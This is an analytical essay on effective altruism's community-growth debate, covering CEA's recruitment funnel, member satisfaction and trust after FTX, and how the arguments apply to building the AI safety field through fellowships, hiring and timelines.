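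The argument starts from the common description of EA as a question, not an ideology. A funnel is meant to move people towards certain careers and donations, so its designer must already have decided which answers are right. Besceli had helped to give organisers an incentive to steer members in this way. When deciding whether to renew a local group's grant, Besceli's team looked mainly for members who had found potentially high-impact jobs, and the organisers who needed the grants often also gave members career advice. Besceli thought EA members had reason to be wary of this, as students would be of a university careers adviser whose job depended on sending them into particular professions.

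The argument then applies Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Besceli thought EA had borrowed its emphasis on growth from technology start-ups, which can count their revenue. "The most good" is harder to measure, so community builders count career changes or conference attendance instead and gradually lose sight of what these numbers were meant to represent.

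Cheng's experience supports this part of the criticism. She was proud that her team had met its goals in 2025 and acknowledged that CEA tried not to chase numbers for their own sake. But she wrote that her own work "strayed closer to this than I was comfortable with". Arguments about scandals and personalities attracted the most activity on the Forum and produced the worst discussions. She would have preferred a smaller, healthier Forum and wanted a system for rejecting weak posts, which would have reduced the number of people posting.

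McCurdy replied to Besceli in June 2026, while she was still CEA's head of growth. She agreed that it is important for EA to remain a question, but wrote that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone". In her view, metrics, though imperfect, show whether people are acting. CEA has internal rules against pursuing numbers at the expense of impact. In 2025, for example, it held back from advertising the Opportunities Board because it doubted that the service was ready for more users.

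Tristan Katz, a member in Switzerland, saw no conflict between teaching answers and encouraging inquiry. A science teacher explains how greenhouse gases warm the planet, still teaches pupils to question evidence, and may encourage some of them to become climate scientists. Another commenter asked whether EA's conclusions were as secure as cell biology. Katz said they were closer to economics or conservation biology, and a third commenter thought some were less secure than even economics. The analogy also doesn't address Besceli's point about incentives, because a science teacher's salary doesn't depend on how many pupils become climate scientists.

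This disagreement will matter more if CEA carries out its plans for 2027. CEA wants to focus on how many people make contributions on the scale of a career change, because these reflect impact better than website visits do. But Besceli regrets having rewarded this kind of result.

### Who joins and who drifts away

Besceli also argued that growth makes a community more uniform. Some people accept EA's principles but doubt its usual conclusions or its preference for numbers and economic reasoning. Others may see these people as less committed, so they get fewer opportunities and gradually leave. Each departure makes the remaining members more alike, which makes the next dissenter less comfortable. Recruitment speeds this up because people who already agree are easier to attract. Besceli credited CEA with some countermeasures, including a contest for criticism of EA, but thought them too weak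 to stop the process.

Long-standing members also have little reason to stay once they have found the job the funnel was leading them to. Many call themselves "EA-adjacent" or avoid the label. Besceli knew no experienced member who belonged to a local group, and feared that newcomers would no longer learn the habits of thought that experienced people pass on by example.

Other long-standing members disagreed about what this meant. Arden Koehler said they still donated, worked on important problems and discussed how to do good, but with friends and colleagues instead of on the Forum. Another commenter added that people with EA jobs often don't want more EA events in the evening, and that local organisers may have less experience than they do. If these accounts are right, experienced members would have withdrawn from public events even without a growth strategy. But Ryan Carey, who had earlier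 written about the slowdown in recruitment, agreed with Besceli that EA no longer felt intellectually lively.

James Herbert, another commenter, pointed to the 2024 EA Survey, which gives some support to both sides. Average satisfaction with the community was 7.26 out of 10 in 2020, 7.16 in 2022 and 7.11 in 2024, a decline that was not statistically significant. Satisfaction varied more between cohorts, averaging 6.25 among respondents who joined before 2010 and 7.55 among those who joined in 2024. But long-standing and newer members considered themselves about equally likely to remain involved for another three years.

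So Besceli was right that the longest-standing members are less satisfied. CEA's growth strategy can't have caused this, because the survey came before it and older cohorts were already less satisfied before FTX collapsed. Earlier recruitment methods, including the grants Besceli managed, might have contributed. The survey omits most people who left. If they were the least satisfied, the true gap between cohorts may be wider.

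### Trust and reputation after FTX

CEA's strategy treats much of the damage from FTX as damage to EA's brand, which better communication might repair. Besceli replied that FTX was also a problem within EA. EA's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so members had good reason to trust them less. Better governance, openness and accountability might solve that problem in a way that advertising can't. Besceli was also uneasy about CEA's wish for "honest and positive messaging", because some true and important things about EA are not positive.

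Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, had raised a similar concern when CEA announced the strategy. He thought newcomers who knew little about EA could lower morale as well as raise it, and that some members might read the emphasis on growth as a refusal to acknowledge past failures. He would have put more effort into improving governance and explaining what had gone wrong. McCurdy answered that CEA wanted moderate growth over several years, that keeping existing members was part of it, and that she was resisting any attempt to lower entry standards. She also admitted that CEA might prioritise growth too much because it already had programmes suited to it. Nanda concluded that they probably disagreed little about what to do, though he still found the word "growth" unhelpful.

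Members' survey answers suggest that the loss of trust was real but limited. About a year after FTX collapsed, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 people for *Updates on community health survey results* (2024). Of these, 46% wanted EA to change more in response than it already had, while 26% disagreed. Most respondents still trusted CEA, but they trusted both 80,000 Hours and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy more, by over 0.8 standard deviations. Trust in CEA had also fallen slightly since December 2022. Among those who explained their dissatisfaction, the most cited reason was how EA chose its causes, which 22% called very important, compared with 20% for leadership and 13% for FTX itself.

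In the same survey, almost a third of respondents had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, 15% had temporarily stopped promoting EA altogether, and only 6% had stopped for good. In Cotton-Barratt's model, members spread awareness, so a scandal that leads committed members to promote EA less would slow growth even if outsiders' opinions had not changed.

Outsiders seem to have been less troubled. According to CEA, research by Rethink Priorities in early 2025 found that people familiar with EA viewed it mostly favourably, much as they had a year earlier. CEA doubted that its own efforts had made any measurable difference. Most of the public knew little about EA. McCurdy also cited a study of New York University students suggesting that more than five times as many were sympathetic to EA's ideas as were both sympathetic and familiar with EA. These findings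 suggest that EA has plenty of room to grow. But people who know about EA may have looked into it because its ideas appealed to them, and a comparison with 2024 can't show how much goodwill EA lost in 2022.

### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Richard Y Chappell agreed with Besceli that growth spreads EA's faults if EA is working badly, but pointed out that forgoing growth would sacrifice a great deal if EA is working well. Cotton-Barratt's formula gives a rough idea of the loss. For a movement of 10,000 people that will eventually reach 100,000, a year's delay loses 90,000 years of members' work. If the pause restored enough trust to make the final size 10% larger, it would make up the loss about nine years after the movement reached its plateau. If it made the final size only 1% larger, that would take about 90 years.

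A pause for repairs therefore has to achieve a lot to be worthwhile, at least if it stops growth for a year. Besceli's proposals might not require a pause. CEA could, for example, stop judging local groups by their members' jobs while still advertising its conferences. It could also publish less flattering information about EA, though this might put off some recruits.

Recruiting individuals more slowly may have advantages too. One volunteer in London encouraged people to try giving for a limited period before promising 10% of their income for life, and worried that Giving What We Can's goal of a million donors would encourage hasty promises. James Rayton, replying for the organisation, said that people who began with a trial pledge later gave more over the course of their full pledge. A trial may help people keep their promise, or people who choose a trial may already be more careful and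 committed.

David Manheim drew a different conclusion from Besceli's criticism. He wanted EA's ideas to spread much further and EA itself to matter less as a community or an identity. Anyone who gave effectively or chose a career for its impact would count as a success, whether or not they had attended an EA event or liked the movement. Recruiters would then have less reason to select people for their beliefs. But CEA's funnel counts only people who use CEA's programmes, so it would miss most of these successes.

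## Does the argument apply to AI safety?

When few people took catastrophic risks from AI seriously, EA recruited many of the first people to work on them. AI safety, the effort to prevent such catastrophes, now has its own research groups, training programmes and student societies, and on some campuses its groups are displacing EA groups. Someone who mainly wants more people working on the problem can therefore recruit directly for AI safety. Much of the case for slow growth is that a whole way of thinking is hard to teach, so it may not apply to a field that only needs people to work on one problem.

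### How large the field is

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 1,100 full-time workers in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The growth rates in the table are based on these two estimates.

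| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, advocacy and other non-technical work | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

Some of the non-technical growth probably comes from more thorough counting. In the 2025 list, non-technical organisations founded by 2022 have 294 staff, nearly three times the 2022 estimate for all non-technical work. Either these organisations almost tripled their staff in three years or the first count missed many people. The technical figures are more consistent, with about 360 staff at organisations that already existed in 2022. McAleese's own growth rates, fitted to the period since 2010, are 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

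Readers found errors in both directions. McAleese had counted 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a reader from the center put its technical safety staff at about 18. The same reader said the list omitted Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without calling it that. A reader from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. McAleese agreed that the total really measures employment at AI safety organisations.

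Technical AI safety research grew at about the same rate as the tiers of CEA's engagement funnel did in 2025. But EA had shrunk from its peak in the preceding years while AI safety kept growing, so AI safety almost certainly grew faster than EA over the full three years.

### Recruiting for a problem

Freeman had expected this in 2022, when he wrote that AI safety or animal welfare could become much bigger than EA, and much more quickly. A commenter suggested that this was because conclusions take less explaining than a method of reasoning and give people something definite to do. An engineer who protects an AI company's models from theft has to understand the threat, but doesn't need a view on how to compare it with malaria. The same commenter thought, however, that an open question might attract more people in the end.

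Environmental work shows how large a field can become when few of its workers have to share a philosophy. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated that the country had the equivalent of 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023, over 600 times McAleese's total for AI safety. Some of the people in those jobs may not have cared much about the climate.

Besceli also argues that people who promote EA to move others into AI safety should do outreach for AI safety directly, because that would be more honest. Newcomers would then know what the recruiters wanted, and EA groups would have less reason to treat the question of how to do the most good as settled.

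However, the comparison with green jobs depends on people knowing what work needs doing. Engineers know how to build a wind turbine, but nobody has an equally reliable design for a safe transition to advanced AI. If the field grew quickly around an agreed problem, most of its recruits could end up working on the wrong solutions.

### What EA might still add

This uncertainty is central to Arden Koehler's *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025). Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, compares the effort to make AI go well to a start-up that is still testing products, rather than a factory that can simply add workers. It needs people who can change their plans as AI changes and who will ask explicitly moral questions, such as whether AI systems should have rights. Koehler thinks EA trains people to do this better than the professional AI safety field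 does, but also thinks it would be reasonable to teach these habits within AI safety, which would make EA's own growth less important.

Commenters on the memo reported that EA still produced many of the best recruits. One, a funder at Open Philanthropy, thought that people from EA were still outperforming others in the field, for example by starting new research agendas. This is weak evidence, because many of the people judging belong to EA themselves, and because EA members entered the field early and have had longer to rise in it. Another commenter thought that teaching EA's concepts achieved little except with people who were already inclined towards them. If so, much of EA's contribution is finding suitable people, which an AI safety group might also be able to do.

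In 2025, William MacAskill argued more broadly that EA should help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. This would include work on the welfare of AI systems, the risk of AI-assisted coups and the governance of space. Technical AI safety already had fellowships and, at some companies, starting pay of around $1 million a year including shares. There was almost no route into the other areas. MacAskill therefore thought that people entering those areas would generally do more good than additional safety researchers.

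He did not conclude that EA should make growth its priority. He described the movement with a formula that economists use for production:

value = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

K is money, L is labour, and A stands for the movement's culture, institutions and knowledge. MacAskill set α below one half because he thought this work depended more on labour than on money. If money and labour both double, so does the gain from improving A by 10%. He expected both to increase a great deal, so he thought improving EA's culture had become more valuable than adding people.

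In the formula, a 10% improvement in A adds as much value as 10% more money and labour, so which is better depends on how much money and effort each takes. Diminishing returns, which MacAskill also expected, favour culture. If value rises with the square root of the combined inputs, a 10% improvement in A is worth as much as 21% more money and people. But nobody knows how to measure a 10% improvement in culture, let alone how much money and effort it would take.

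### Supervisors, projects and fans

At present, AI safety has far more applicants than places. MATS, a research fellowship, pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) describes how it chose its fellows for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
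| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. To double its intake at that ratio, it would need another 100 mentors, equal to a sixth of the technical staff in McAleese's count. MATS (2026) is instead moving to three fellowships a year, which creates more places but takes more of the existing mentors' time unless it finds new ones.

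An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the field a year earlier. Some people attend more than one fellowship, but a field of 1,100 that grows by 40% adds only about 440 jobs a year. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that experienced researchers were so scarce that organisations mostly hired people who needed little supervision. More publicity aimed at students would mainly increase the number of people waiting for jobs, while a few more research managers could reduce it.

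Supervision may not be the only limit, because many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. They may have too few good applicants, or they may be rejecting good ones by mistake, since even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. Experienced managers and operations staff are also hard to find. MATS added a track to its autumn 2026 fellowship for people who want to found organisations or build the field.

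In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that a lack of credible direct work was holding back attention to existential risk. He advised people to choose projects that showed the problem could be worked on, even if other projects would have a larger immediate effect. Technical AI safety has largely overcome this obstacle. McAleese listed 67 active organisations, including groups that test AI models for dangerous abilities and groups that study how the models work internally. Cotton-Barratt's advice still fits the newer areas that MacAskill wants EA to enter. MacAskill compared them to AI risk in about 2014, and expected most interested people to pursue other careers until there were organisations to join.

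The economist Robin Hanson thought that too many supporters could make a field less credible. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said that 100 experts could give measured warnings much more easily without 100,000 fans shouting alongside them. Fans had brought money and attention to AI risk, but nobody could control what they said. He compared them to enthusiasts who have said for 50 years that it is time to colonise space, so that people may have stopped listening by the time it is.

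Hanson also thought it was too early to build the field, because human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He compared building it then to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. AI has since advanced much faster than most people expected, so building the field now fits his own rule that a field should be built shortly before it is needed.

Hanson's worry about fans doesn't depend on the date, though it applies mainly to predictions that fail. He pointed out that an engineer who says a pipe could break keeps more credibility than one who says it will break soon. His example of a field without fans was computer security, where experts give accurate warnings that most firms ignore, so a field can also have too few fans. In an EA Forum discussion, one editor thought that Hanson's point mattered most for existential risks, but that foolish-sounding supporters could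 make experts on many subjects harder to take seriously.

### How soon the work has to pay off

The value of a recruit also depends on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach or surpass human abilities. Suppose AI safety grows by 40% a year and its members cause all the growth. One extra member today then becomes 1.4 extra members next year and 1.96 the year after. The table shows their total work up to a date after which any more would come too late. Its last column assumes every recruit needs three years before contributing, which is MacAskill's estimate for most student members of EA groups.

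| Years left | Work by one trained person who recruits nobody | Extra work from one recruit, no training needed | Extra work from one recruit, three years' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years | 4.4 years | 0 |
| 5 | 5 years | 11 years | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 10 years | 70 years | 24 years |

Recruiting students is very valuable if ten years are left but adds nothing if only three are, although an experienced engineer could still help in that time. All the figures for recruits are probably too high, because much of the recent interest in AI safety comes from progress in AI and would have arisen anyway.

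Someone who thinks timelines of three and ten years are equally likely would expect 12 years of work from a student recruit and 6.5 from the trained person. All of the student's value comes from the ten-year timeline. MacAskill similarly argued that people shouldn't plan only for the shortest timelines, since longer ones give movements time to grow.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, short timelines also strengthen the case for raising awareness, because they make early work count for more. The controversial stunt he models becomes a net loss only about eight years after the movement stops growing, so the stunt would do more good than harm if the decisive moment came before then.

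But he made an exception for causes that depend on policy, where avoiding opposition could be particularly important. Nearly half of the people in McAleese's count do non-technical work, much of it on governance. A stunt that angers legislators can do harm within months. Publicity is therefore easier to justify for a campaign to recruit engineers than for one to pass a law.

In an anonymous 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, one person argued that short AI timelines are a reason not to turn EA into a mass movement. Public outreach would take up leaders' time when they had urgent work to do. It would also probably be deceptive, because leaders who expected the world to change beyond recognition within ten years were unlikely to say so in their advertisements. The interviewee thought EA should become a mass movement if timelines were long, because movements die out if they fail to pass their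 ideas and expertise to younger people. Uncertainty had left EA ambivalent, which the interviewee disliked but thought might be better than committing to either course.

The objection about deception is much weaker for AI safety outreach. A group that recruits openly for the field can tell people what it expects AI to do. McAleese's list includes two campaigning organisations, Pause AI and ControlAI, which together have about 30 staff. The objection about leaders' time still applies, especially when those leaders are also needed as mentors.

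### Where the recruits go

AI companies employ many safety researchers. In 2026, some EA members feared that the movement would become a recruiting channel for one such company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Others answered that jobs at Anthropic were a small share of the total and that donations from its staff could do a great deal of good.

In McAleese's 2025 count, Anthropic had 40 of about 600 technical safety workers, or 7%. That supports the claim that the share is small, but only for technical safety work. The count leaves out Anthropic's policy staff and everyone who joined to build or sell its models, and it doesn't show how many employees came through EA.

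Anthropic's relationship with EA is also disputed. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* discusses a Wired article in which the company's president, Daniela Amodei, said she did not identify with effective altruism and called it "a bit of an outdated term". Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of EA's best-known philanthropic organisations and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists there but that EA was not a theme of the organisation.

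Anthropic's founders have committed to giving away most of their wealth, and MacAskill expected the rising value of AI companies to produce billions of dollars in new donations from hundreds of people. That money could pay for mentors and for projects in neglected areas. But it would also make EA dependent on the fortunes of a young company, as it was on FTX, and organisations hoping for donations might hesitate to criticise the donors' employer.

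Koehler thinks that moral communities help people resist money and status, which are unusually strong temptations in AI. But one commenter on Koehler's memo observed that it can become harder to tell how altruistic people are from their AI work alone. A researcher may join Anthropic to make AI safer, to earn a very high salary, or both. Recruiting for AI safety directly, as Besceli suggests, would make the recruiters' purpose clearer, but many of their recruits would still go to the same companies.
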